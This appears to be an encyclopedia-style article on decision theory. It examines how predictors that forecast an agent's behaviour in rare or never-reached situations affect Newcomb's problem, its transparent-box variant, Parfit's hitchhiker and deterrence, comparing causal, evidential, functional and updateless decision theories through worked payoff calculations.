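# Predictors that judge an agent by what it would do in situations it rarely or never faces

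## Background: predictors, policies and rare situations

In decision theory, a predictor is someone or something that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Examples include a lender assessing a borrower and a government guessing whether another would retaliate. Much of the philosophical literature on predictors grew out of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent is certain to face the choice that the predictor has forecast. When the forecast instead concerns a situation that will probably never arise, or one that the forecast itself prevents, what the agent would do there matters mainly because of what other people expect. A mistaken expectation can harm the agent greatly without anyone ever discovering the mistake.

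### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent sees two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. He may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined him and forecast his choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected him to one-box and left the box empty if she expected him to two-box. She cannot change the contents afterwards, and her forecasts are usually right.

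Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the puzzle's conditions. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not see the future. She is right with the same probability R about people who take one box and people who take two. The agent has good evidence for R, and nothing else he knows about himself should change that estimate. Only the money from a single episode counts, so nobody one-boxes to build a reputation. Under these conditions, one-boxers receive R × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxers receive (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. At R = 0.95, the accuracy assumed in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, one-boxers average $950,000 and two-boxers $51,000. One-boxers receive more on average for any R above 0.5005, so the puzzle does not require a near-perfect predictor.

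The argument for two-boxing is that the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. A friend who had looked inside would advise taking both whether she had seen a million dollars or nothing, so the agent can follow her advice without asking for it. One-boxers answer that they end up richer. Two-boxers reply that the predictor gave one-boxers better options to begin with. Business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but not because they bought expensive tickets. After fifty-seven years, as Neal notes, there is no consensus. He thinks two-boxing is right against any predictor who works from statistical patterns.

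### Acts and policies

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines a policy as a mapping from observations to actions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing relevant between the forecast and the choice, so a predictor who has forecast his act has forecast his whole policy. If the agent observes something before choosing, his act is only part of his policy. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies, and any single run of events shows only what the agent does after one of the observations.

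A predictor of acts forecasts what the agent will do, while a predictor of policies forecasts what he would do if he made a given observation, whether or not he ever makes it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw separate causal diagrams for the two in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The distinction matters because an agent who sees the forecast can respond to it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that if he is set on doing the opposite of whatever he is told, nobody can both forecast his act correctly and tell him the forecast. A forecast of his policy avoids this problem, because even this agent has a definite response to seeing a full box.

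### Four decision theories and one flood

The main theories give different answers in a small example. A patron forecasts whether her tenant would give $100 to the repair fund if a flood struck the valley this year. If she expects him to give, she puts $1,000 in a sealed envelope for him. If she expects him to refuse, she leaves the envelope empty. He receives it at the end of the year whether or not there is a flood. Her forecasts are right 95% of the time, both for people who would give and for people who would refuse. The chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000, whatever she forecasts. The tenant knows all this and cares only about his own money. The flood has now come, and he must decide whether to give the $100.

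Under causal decision theory (CDT), he chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the value of an act a as E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. The envelope is already full or empty, so giving would cost him $100 and bring about nothing in return, and he refuses.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), he chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, E(U | A = a). Giving is evidence that the patron foresaw giving. If he gives, he expects the envelope to be worth $950 and to end up with $850, compared with $50 if he refuses, so he gives. But he must also condition on everything else he knows. If he had received and opened the envelope before the flood, his act would be no further evidence about its contents, and he would refuse.

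In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of his decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. If the patron forecasts by modelling how the tenant thinks, the output of his procedure also affects her forecast, and an output of "give" usually goes with a full envelope. MacDermott and colleagues formalise functional decision theory (FDT) as an intervention on the agent's decision rule, with no conditioning on what he has observed. A tenant who follows FDT therefore gives even after opening the envelope. His choice depends on how the forecast is linked to it. If the patron instead relied on an inherited trait that the tenant cannot detect in himself and that merely tends to accompany generosity, a follower of FDT would refuse, while a follower of EDT with a sealed envelope would still give.

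Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy with the highest expected value as calculated before any observation. At the start of the year, the policy of giving in a flood is worth $950 minus a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $100, or $949.90. The policy of refusing is worth $50. So the tenant gives, whatever he has learned since. FDT is closely related to UDT and agrees with it here. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to define FDT in terms of policies too, and that doing so makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents.

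The disagreement is partly about whether to evaluate a choice before the agent makes an observation (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post). Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which the two evaluations favor different choices, even though no one announces a prediction of what the player will do. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob, who is good at reasoning about her. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If she always hides her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing when she draws one, but Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar when she draws a high one. Once she has seen a low card, showing it is therefore better ex post, but always hiding is better ex ante because its expected loss is 25 cents rather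 than 50.

The main dispute is whether an agent should act on the ex ante sum once he is standing in the flood. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that FDT gives "insane" advice in such cases. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. The complaint applies here because a causal decision theorist need not accept expected money before the observation as the test of a choice made afterwards.

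### When the costly disposition pays

Let p be the probability of the situation, k the cost of the demanding act there, and B the benefit of a favourable forecast. Write q₁ for the probability that the predictor expects the demanding act from an agent who really would perform it, and q₀ for the probability that she expects it from one who would not. Ex ante the demanding disposition is worth q₁B − pk and the easy one q₀B. With s = q₁ − q₀, the difference that the agent's real disposition makes to the forecast, the demanding act pays if

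sB > pk.

In the flood, B = $1,000, k = $100 and p = 0.001, so the right-hand side is ten cents and the break-even value of s is 0.0001. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, s = 2R − 1, and the break-even accuracy is 50.005%. Newcomb's problem is the case p = 1. In the simulations of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a predictor of accuracy α takes as input the probability x that an agent one-boxes, and forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)x + (1 − α). Changing x from 0 to 1 changes the forecast probability by 2α − 1, so s = 2α − 1. One-boxing was the best policy in those simulations when α was above 0.55, which corresponds to s above 0.1. The condition gives the same threshold when the prize is ten times the sure sum.

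As p falls, the direct stake vanishes and the stake in the forecast stays where it was:

| Probability of the flood, p | Direct stake, pk | Break-even s | Stake in the forecast at 95% accuracy, sB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 0.1 | $900 |
| 0.1 | $10 | 0.01 | $900 |
| 0.001 | $0.10 | 0.0001 | $900 |
| 0.000001 | $0.0001 | 0.0000001 | $900 |

The outcome depends on s, and a high hit rate does not guarantee a high s. Neal discusses an old objection of Isaac Levi's, that a predictor can be right nearly always without being accurate about each kind of agent. In a valley where 99% of tenants would refuse, a patron who expects everyone to refuse is right 99% of the time, but her s is zero and no giver ever gets a full envelope.

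The table also holds s fixed, but s may well fall as floods become rarer. A patron might know the tenant only from watching him for one earlier year, and otherwise guess blindly. She then learns his disposition only if that year brought a flood, so s is 0.001. The disposition to give now has an expected cost of ten cents in each of the two years and brings him an expected $1. It still pays, because p multiplies both the cost and the benefit and cancels, so the disposition pays whenever B exceeds 2k. A patron who can judge his character or follow his reasoning can learn his disposition without a flood, so her s need not fall with p.

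How s comes about matters to a causal decision theorist even ex ante. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, observe that if the predictor bases her forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT favours two-boxing at every point after the birth, since no later commitment could affect the forecast. If she simulates the agent instead, CDT can favour one-boxing. An agent who thinks he is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person gains $499,500 in expectation by one-boxing, because if he is the simulation, his choice causes the box to be filled.

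Rarity strengthens this reasoning. Suppose the patron simulates the tenant in a flood every year, while a real flood comes once in a thousand years. Under the rule known as thirding, the tenant divides his credence in proportion to the expected number of copies of himself. If he sees a flood, he should therefore think he is a thousand times more likely to be simulated than real. He then weighs $1,000 a thousand times as heavily as $100, which is the same as weighing B against pk. So a causal decision theorist gives after all, provided that the simulated tenant cares about the real one's money. Cooper and colleagues explain this agreement by citing a general result by Piccione and Rubinstein that CDT with thirding is compatible with the ex ante optimal policy when all the dependence runs through exact copies.

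### When the forecast itself makes the situation rare

The tenant stays dry in most years by chance. In other cases, the predictor's response decides whether the situation arises. (An improbable situation differs from an improbable action, which the agent could take at any time but almost never does.) In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a man is dying in a desert. A driver will take him to the city if she believes that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once he is in the city, he has nothing to gain by paying. Followers of both CDT and EDT would keep the money, so the driver nearly always leaves them behind.

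Here the probability of reaching the choice is the probability of a favourable forecast. A payer's disposition is worth q₁(B − k) and a refuser's is worth q₀B, so paying is better ex ante if sB > q₁k. With the numbers above, sB is $980,000 and q₁k is $990. Only one refuser in a hundred reaches the city, and with a perfect lie detector none would. Threats reverse the pattern. A blackmailer who foresees refusal sends no threat, so the agent who would lose by acting on its disposition has to do so only after a misprediction.

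A misprediction can also be disproved in the valley but not in the desert. A generous tenant wrongly forecast to refuse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing otherwise. An honest hitchhiker whom the driver takes for a liar has no chance, because he could show that he pays only in the city, and the driver, expecting him not to pay, won't take him there.

### The price of a wrong forecast

A misprediction costs the generous tenant the whole $1,000, whether or not there is a flood. At 95% accuracy, his expected loss from the patron's errors is $50, which is 500 times what he expects to spend on flood relief. No one is likely to discover the error either, because the chance of no flood is 99% over ten years and still about 90% over a century.

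In the textbook version of Newcomb's problem, the agent trusts the predictor because many people have already made the choice and she has almost always predicted it correctly. Rare situations don't provide such a record. A patron with a thousand tenants in a thousand separate valleys would see one of them tested in an average year, which is too few for her to improve her method or for the tenants to estimate R. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar problem within an agent's own reasoning. If he wrongly expects an action to turn out badly, he avoids it and may never get the feedback that would have corrected him.

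A mispredicted tenant cannot recover his loss even if a flood comes. Giving his $100 would prove the patron wrong, but his envelope would still be empty. Proving her wrong would help him only if she made another forecast and took his payment into account, which Neal's restriction to a single episode rules out.

### Correct forecasts and favourable ones

Both the generous tenant and the refuser want the patron to expect generosity. The generous tenant also wants her to be accurate, but only because an accurate forecast of him is favourable. If her accuracy rises from 60% to 99%, the expected amount in his envelope rises from $600 to $990, while the expected amount in the refuser's falls from $400 to $10.

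The tenant would make the most money if the patron were certain he would give, but he refused if the flood came. That would be worth $1,000 to him, compared with $999.90 for a tenant who really would give and whom the patron predicts perfectly. The difference is pk, or ten cents, so any deception that costs more than ten cents to keep up is worse for the tenant than really being disposed to give, as long as the patron can recognise that disposition. The patron's remaining errors matter far more to both kinds of tenant. If she is 95% accurate, a giver would pay up to $50 for a patron who never errs, and a refuser would pay up to $50 to keep her at 95%.

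## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In this version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The agent sees $1,000 in the small box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the large one, and he can take the large box alone or both. The predictor put the million in the large box if and only if she expected him to take only that box on seeing both full. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent who sees both boxes full should leave the $1,000, because the people who would do so are the ones who usually find the million. They acknowledge that the most common view is that he should take both.

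This version is credited to Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006). In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Greene points to an earlier variant by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which the subject takes the contents of the opaque box first, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the thousand dollars too. Greene also notes that Parfit, David Gauthier and John Broome use "transparent" to describe an agent whom others can predict, rather than boxes the agent can see into.

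### Which behaviour the predictor forecasts

An agent who can see inside the large box has four possible policies. In the usual version of the problem, the predictor considers only what he would do if the box were full. MacDermott and colleagues state the rule this way, and so does *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020). What he would do at an empty box then doesn't affect the prediction, so he may as well take the $1,000. A reader commenting on *Coherent Care*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the resulting policy, which is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty.

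Under a stricter rule, the predictor fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the small one behind whatever he sees in the large one. The table gives average winnings under both rules, assuming she is right 99% of the time about every kind of agent.

| Policy | Forecast covers a full box only | Forecast covers full and empty boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
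| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $10,010 | $10,010 |

Under the stricter rule, an agent qualifies for the million only if he would leave the $1,000 even when he sees that the other box is empty, and go home with nothing. He has to do this only once in a hundred times, when the predictor has misjudged him, and his willingness to do it raises his expected winnings by $979,010. Under the usual rule, an agent who always one-boxes gives up $1,000 in the same rare situation and gains nothing by it, so his average is $10 below the best. The rest of the discussion assumes the usual rule. "One-boxer" will mean someone who leaves the $1,000 at a full box and takes it at an empty one, and "two-boxer" someone who always takes both.

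### What accuracy is worth

Let q be the probability that the predictor is right about what an agent would do at a full box. A one-boxer finds the million with probability q and otherwise takes $1,000. A two-boxer finds it with probability 1 − q and always takes the $1,000 as well. Their average winnings are

one-boxer: $1,000 + $999,000q

two-boxer: $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q.

The two policies have equal expected payoffs at q = 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. This is lower than the break-even accuracy of 0.5005 with an opaque box, because a one-boxer who can see the boxes gives up the $1,000 only when the large one is full. At break-even that happens about half the time, so he gives up about $500 on average instead of $1,000.

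Each additional percentage point of accuracy raises the one-boxer's expected payoff by $9,990 and lowers the two-boxer's by $10,000. The amounts differ because a mispredicted one-boxer still collects the $1,000, so the error costs him $999,000, while a mispredicted two-boxer gains the full $1 million. At 99% accuracy, the one-boxer expects to give up $990 by leaving the small box behind and to lose $9,990 through the predictor's errors. He would therefore gain about ten times as much from a perfect predictor as from a way to keep the $1,000 without affecting the prediction.

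### How a one-boxer gets locked out

A one-boxer whom the predictor mistakes for a two-boxer finds the large box empty. He would have left the $1,000 if the large box had been full, but since it is empty, he takes the $1,000. A two-boxer in his place would do the same, so his behavior can't distinguish him from the people the predictor correctly identified as two-boxers.

Suppose that 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor who is right 99% of the time about each kind. She fills the box for 990 one-boxers and, by mistake, for 10 two-boxers. Anyone watching the people with full boxes can see these 10 mistakes, because the two-boxers take everything. She also mistakenly leaves the box empty for 10 one-boxers, who each lose $999,000 as a result. Observers can't identify these mistakes by watching, because all 1,000 people with empty boxes take the $1,000.

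A predictor who fills fewer boxes could be wrong much more often and look better. If she never fills the box for a two-boxer, but also leaves it empty for half of the 1,000 one-boxers, she fills 500 boxes and every recipient leaves the $1,000. Her visible record is perfect, although she has misjudged 500 one-boxers.

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the mathematics and philosophy website Arbital, describes a version in which everyone who has seen a full box has one-boxed, and some people who saw an empty one have been indignant. It says these people are probably wrong about what they would have done with a full box, given the predictor's accuracy in the cases anyone can test. But those cases show only how often she fills the box for someone who then takes both. They would support the article's conclusion if she were about as accurate when she leaves the box empty, and the record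 of full boxes is no evidence of that.

A one-boxer who is wrongly given an empty box can't prove the predictor's mistake by leaving the $1,000, because she predicted only what he would do if he saw a full box. Telling her that he would have one-boxed won't prove it either, because a two-boxer could say the same. She could find such errors only by filling some of the boxes she would otherwise leave empty. In the population with 99% accuracy, one in every hundred people with an empty box is a one-boxer, so she would have to fill about a hundred of those boxes, at a cost of $100 million, to find one.

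### What each decision theory recommends

The theories agree about an empty box: the agent should take the $1,000. They disagree about a full one.

When an agent who follows CDT sees the million, he compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one and takes both, because his choice cannot remove the million already there. (The comparison changes if he thinks he may be the predictor's simulation.) An accurate predictor can follow this reasoning, so the agent nearly always finds the million-dollar box empty. If he had heard about the problem before she made her prediction, he would have paid up to $979,010 to bind himself to one-boxing, but once he saw the full box, he would pay up to $1,000 to be released.

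An agent who follows EDT also takes both boxes here, although he would one-box if the box were opaque. Arbital explains that because he can already see the contents, he learns nothing more about them from his choice. If he sees the million, he compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so he usually finds the large box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that he would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor foresaw the blindfold and predicted what he would do while wearing it, he would one-box and average $990,000 instead of $11,000, so he should be willing to pay up to $979,000 not to see the boxes.

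EDT recommends one-boxing when the box is opaque and two-boxing when it is transparent, and causal decision theorists can use this difference against it. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, discusses a friend who has looked into the opaque box and would advise two-boxing. With transparent boxes, the agent has the friend's information himself, and a follower of EDT switches to two-boxing. Greene discusses a related principle, from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, that if someone can infer which option he would think best whatever full information revealed, he should choose it now. On Greene's reading, the principle requires only that a theory treat the opaque and transparent problems alike, so it counts against EDT's recommendations but not against one-boxing in both problems.

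Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its own algorithm. In the version without updatelessness, the agent also updates on what it sees, so it believes that the box is full. It still one-boxes because, as Arbital describes its reasoning, if its algorithm had produced "take both", the predictor would have foreseen this and the box would have been empty. Arbital adds that this version of TDT happens to find the best behaviour here but does not generally do so in problems of this class. It can fail when chance, rather than a prediction about the agent, has determined what the agent sees.

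A follower of FDT who finds the large box full takes only that box and leaves the $1,000, because he compares the possible outputs of his decision procedure without conditioning on the box being full. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate his expected winnings when the predictor is 99% accurate. Let r be the probability that he takes both boxes on finding the large one empty. If his output for a full box is "take one", he expects $990,000 + $10r. If it is "take both", he expects $10,010 + $990r. He would certainly take the $1,000 if the large box were empty, so r is 1, and he expects $990,010 from "take one" and $11,000 from "take both".

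Strangely, a functional decision theorist who can see a million dollars in the box still reasons that if he took both boxes, that box would probably be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this reasoning on the grounds that the predictor modelled the decision procedure he is now using, so if he imagines the procedure producing a different choice, he should also imagine a different prediction. He therefore holds the predictor's reliability fixed and lets the contents of the box vary, whereas a causal decision theorist holds the contents fixed and accepts that the prediction would have been wrong. Both can accept all the facts of the situation, but they disagree about which ones an agent should keep when he imagines doing something else. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what depends on a decision procedure.

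UDT avoids this question by comparing policies in advance, and an agent who follows it carries out the policy worth $990,010. This leaves open why he should still be guided by that comparison once he knows the box is full.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The man dying in the desert, whom the driver rescues only if she expects him to pay, faces the same problem. Reaching the city corresponds to finding the large box full, staying in the desert corresponds to finding it empty, and keeping the money corresponds to taking both boxes. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* says that an agent who sees two full boxes is in the same scenario as one who has reached the city. Arbital reports no decision theory on which the two problems are dissimilar.

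The payoffs also match. Here a free ride counts as zero, a paid ride as a loss of $1,000, and death as a loss of $1,000,000. If the driver is right 99% of the time, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse to pay lose $990,000. Adding $1,001,000 to each result gives $990,010 and $11,000, the averages for the one-boxer and the two-boxer. So each extra percentage point of the driver's accuracy is also worth $9,990 to an honest passenger and costs a dishonest one $10,000.

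Suppose the driver judges by the man's face as he promises to pay. She detects whether he believes his own promise, so she can predict what he will do no better than he can. A man who sincerely expects to pay, and then changes his mind at the cash machine, gets the ride without paying. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case by assuming that followers of CDT and EDT are clever enough to know what they would do in the city.

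If drivers are right about 99% of people because 99% of people have readable faces, an honest man with a shifty face may have close to no chance of a ride with any driver who passes. His honesty doesn't affect their forecast, so it doesn't help him. He can use the average accuracy to estimate his chances only if he knows of nothing that sets him apart from other people, and he may have no way to find out whether anything does. If a driver leaves him behind, he learns that this driver distrusted him, but not whether the next one will.

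Many philosophers think that the hitchhiker should pay but that the agent with transparent boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to how the stories are told. One makes the money in the box vivid and the other makes death in the desert vivid, and the hitchhiker would also be betraying someone who had saved his life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That seems right, but it counts against the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay as much as the intuition that the agent should take both boxes. If the hitchhiker cares about keeping his promise, he gains something by paying once he is in the city, so even a causal decision theorist may pay. The problems are equivalent only if he cares about nothing but his own life and money, and it is less obvious that such a man should pay.

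### Can an agent defy the forecast?

Some critics think transparent boxes make the problem incoherent. An agent set on doing the opposite of whatever is predicted would take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. It seems that no predictor could be right about this agent, so the problem cannot include a reliable one.

Arbital concedes that no predictor could follow the rule of filling the large box exactly when the agent will end up one-boxing, for every possible agent. But under the usual rule, the predictor needs to know only what the agent would do if the large box were full. The defiant agent would then take both boxes, so she leaves the large box empty. He takes only that box and gets nothing. This doesn't make her prediction wrong, because she never predicted what he would do if the box were empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, defiance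 earns him $10,010 on average, the lowest figure in the table.

Forecasting the actual act would also create a problem with the ordinary one-boxer, who leaves the $1,000 if the box is full and takes it if the box is empty. Either forecast would come true, so a predictor could be right about every such person and still leave them all with $1,000. The usual rule removes this ambiguity as well, but it does so by making the forecast about a situation the agent may never reach. This is also why the predictor's mistakes about one-boxers stay hidden.

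The agent might instead try to defy the predictor by tossing a coin to decide what to do when the box is full, so the problem needs a rule for agents who choose at random. Suppose the chance of a full box rises linearly with the agent's chance of one-boxing, from 1% for a two-boxer to 99% for a one-boxer. An agent who tosses a fair coin then finds the box full half the time. He averages $500,750, which is far more than the two-boxer gets but about half as much as the one-boxer.

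Arbital describes a more profitable trick. If the predictor can foresee anything that might affect the agent's choice, the agent could decide to one-box only if the stock market rises that day. A full box would then be a forecast that the market will rise, and the agent could bet on it before choosing. The trick requires a predictor that can foresee the stock market as well as the agent's behavior, so it wouldn't work with a driver who reads faces.

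None of these replies requires an infallible predictor. If she were infallible, an agent who sees a full box would have to imagine something impossible to consider taking both boxes. Arbital stipulates that she might be wrong partly to avoid this complication.

### Is getting rich a test of rationality?

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" When the box is opaque, evidential decision theorists can ask causal decision theorists this question. When it is transparent, followers of both theories average $11,000, and a follower of FDT or UDT can ask them both. Anyone who thinks EDT wins when theories are judged by how much money their followers make must therefore explain why it fails in the transparent problem.

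Two-boxers often reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene thinks this is a misdescription, because the predictor rewards people she expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. A predictor who paid people for being irrational would pose a very different problem. Greene thinks that someone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents end up worse off.

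Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. To illustrate an unfair problem, they imagine a theory that tells people to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make the theory's followers rich by paying them and punishing everyone else, but this would not be evidence for the theory, because she would be rewarding how they decide rather than what they decide. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard whether the boxes are transparent or opaque. Yudkowsky and Soares have not managed to define fairness precisely, though. If someone punishes everyone who acts as a copy of a particular agent does, that agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

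Greene defends what he calls success-first theories by comparing decision theory to testing medicines, where an experimenter varies one thing and observes the effects. If she varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, people who take both boxes always receive $1,000 more, in the opaque and transparent problems. If she varies the decision theory that people use, starting before the forecast, the theories that recommend one-boxing produce more money in both problems. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about every causal effect but disagree about whether the experiment should test acts or theories.

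He argues for testing theories on the grounds that it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all prevent someone from getting what he wants. He suggests that once these differences are removed, the people who do best should be the most rational. Luck has to be removed because the largest prize, $1,001,000, goes only to two-boxers whom the predictor has misjudged. Comparing the richest individuals would favour them, so the test has to use averages.

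It is harder to state a theory that does well by this standard. Greene examines three:

- Gauthier proposes that if following a plan was best at some earlier time, an agent should carry it out. One-boxing was the best plan before the forecast and two-boxing was the best plan after it, and Gauthier doesn't specify which time counts.
- Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" carries out plans that he actually adopted. He does well if he hears about the predictor in advance. If he first learns of her when he sees the boxes, he has made no resolution, and he takes both.
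- Christopher Meacham would have the agent follow the strategy that he would have chosen with his initial beliefs, before he had any evidence. Greene thinks that Meacham has to interpret this causally if the theory is to handle other cases correctly. The agent must then estimate, without any evidence, whether the forecast still lies ahead. With a nearly perfect predictor and an opaque box, he two-boxes if he gives that less than about one chance in a thousand.

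Greene suggests that FDT might solve Meacham's problem, since its recommendation doesn't depend on when the predictor made the forecast. But Greene's own standard does not favour one-boxing in every case. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent's decision theory could not have caused it. Greene thinks an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. An agent who follows FDT would still one-box if the forecast came from a good model of his reasoning. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem.

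A causal decision theorist can accept Greene's results and still take both boxes. He can agree that he would have been better off with a different theory, and that he should teach it to his children if a predictor is going to examine them. But he denies that this gives him a reason to leave $1,000 behind now. Greene's comparison with medicine doesn't refute him, because it leaves open which variable to test. Nor does the claim that rationality should not be a handicap, since that is close to what the two sides are disputing. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* tests agents against a predictor to find out which perform better in general. Such a contest can show which agents collect more, but using it to judge decision theories assumes that collecting more is the right measure.

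Greene also assumes that the agents have accurate beliefs, including beliefs about the predictor. Outside an idealised problem, such beliefs are hard to form, because people who find an empty box never show what they would have done with a full one. The record of full boxes therefore doesn't show how often the predictor misjudges one-boxers. Even with a good deal of this uncertainty, it can still be better to be a one-boxer. If one-boxers find a full box with probability q₁ and two-boxers with probability q₀, one-boxers do better on average whenever q₁ is more than about 1.001 times q₀. With the stingy predictor who leaves the box empty for half of all one-boxers and every two-boxer, one-boxers average $500,500 and two-boxers get $1,000.

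## Deterrence and blackmail

In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 when the predictor has judged him correctly, with a million dollars in front of him. In deterrence, the agent is disposed to make a bad situation worse for himself, but he has to do so only if the predictor has judged him wrongly. People who foresee his response seldom put him in that situation.

Suppose a defender loses 100 if attacked and 20 more if he retaliates. The attacker holds back if she expects him to retaliate and attacks otherwise. She is right 95% of the time about firm defenders, who would retaliate, and about soft ones, who would not. She therefore attacks a firm defender 5% of the time, and he loses 120 each time, or 6 on average. She attacks a soft defender 95% of the time, and he loses 95 on average. Once she has attacked, however, retaliating only raises the defender's loss from 100 to 120,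 so followers of CDT and EDT would not retaliate. A follower of UDT would, and so would a follower of FDT if the attacker makes her prediction by modelling his reasoning.

The condition sB > pk applies here too. B is the 100 the defender loses if attacked, k is the further 20 he loses by retaliating, and p is the chance that the attacker misjudges a firm defender and attacks him anyway. If the attacker is 95% accurate, sB is 90 and pk is 1. The defender does better by being firm whenever her accuracy is above about 54.5%. A firm defender loses only when the attacker misjudges him.

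A firm defender whom the attacker takes for soft can show that she was wrong, because her attack puts him in the situation she misjudged. A one-boxer who sees an empty box can't show what he would have done with a full one. Suppose the attacker faces 1,000 firm defenders and 1,000 soft ones, and attacks 950 of the soft and 50 of the firm. The 50 firm defenders retaliate, which reveals her mistake but loses them 120 each. She also spares 50 soft defenders she took for firm. Nobody discovers those errors, because soft and firm defenders look the same until they are attacked. These hidden mistakes help soft defenders, whereas the predictor's hidden mistakes with transparent boxes hurt one-boxers.

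Retaliating doesn't win back the 100, and because this is a single episode, it earns the defender no reputation that might protect him later.

### Retaliation in game theory

A game theorist would also need to know what the attacker wants. Suppose she gains 30 from an attack if the defender does nothing and loses 30 if he retaliates. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In one equilibrium of this game, the defender plans to retaliate and the attacker does not attack. She would lose 30 by attacking, and he loses nothing by planning to retaliate because he never has to do it. In another equilibrium, he plans to do nothing and she attacks.

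In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, which game theorists call subgame perfection. The players' strategies must also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be a game by itself, including parts they never reach. The part after an attack contains only the defender's choice between losing 100 and losing 120, so his strategy there must be to do nothing. The attacker can work this out, so only the equilibrium in which she attacks passes the test.

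Selten later gave another test, in which each player's hand may tremble, so that every possible move has at least a small probability. An equilibrium passes if it is the limit of equilibria in games with smaller and smaller trembles. An attacker who means to hold back will occasionally attack by accident. If she does so once in a million times, planning to retaliate lowers the defender's average payoff by 0.00002 and gains him nothing. He should therefore plan to do nothing, however rare the accidents are.

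In the terms used earlier, the tremble makes p positive, but Selten's method keeps s at zero. It tests the defender's strategy by varying it while holding the attacker's fixed, so the defender's disposition has no influence on whether she attacks. If she can read his disposition, a change in it also changes her forecast. Game theorists can represent this by adding an earlier move, in which the defender binds himself to retaliate and the attacker sees him do it. He then has no choice left after an attack, and subgame perfection recommends that he bind himself. The two analyses disagree about what the defender should do only if she can read his disposition but he remains free to change his mind.

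Being readable may not protect a firm defender if firm defenders are rare. Suppose only 1% of defenders are firm. The attacker recognises 95% of them but mistakes 5% of the soft ones for firm, so only about 16% of the defenders who look firm really are. With the payoffs above, she does best to attack anyone who is more likely than not to be soft, so she attacks everybody. Once more than 5% of defenders are firm, she spares those who look firm. If more than 95% are firm, she attacks no one, and the few soft defenders are safe as well. The assumption that she holds back whenever she "predicts" retaliation is therefore true only if enough defenders are firm.

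### Kavka's paradoxes

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) considers a nation whose only reliable protection against nuclear attack is the threat of nuclear retaliation. If it bluffs, its rival will probably find out through leaks or espionage. But if the rival did attack, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might endanger the human race.

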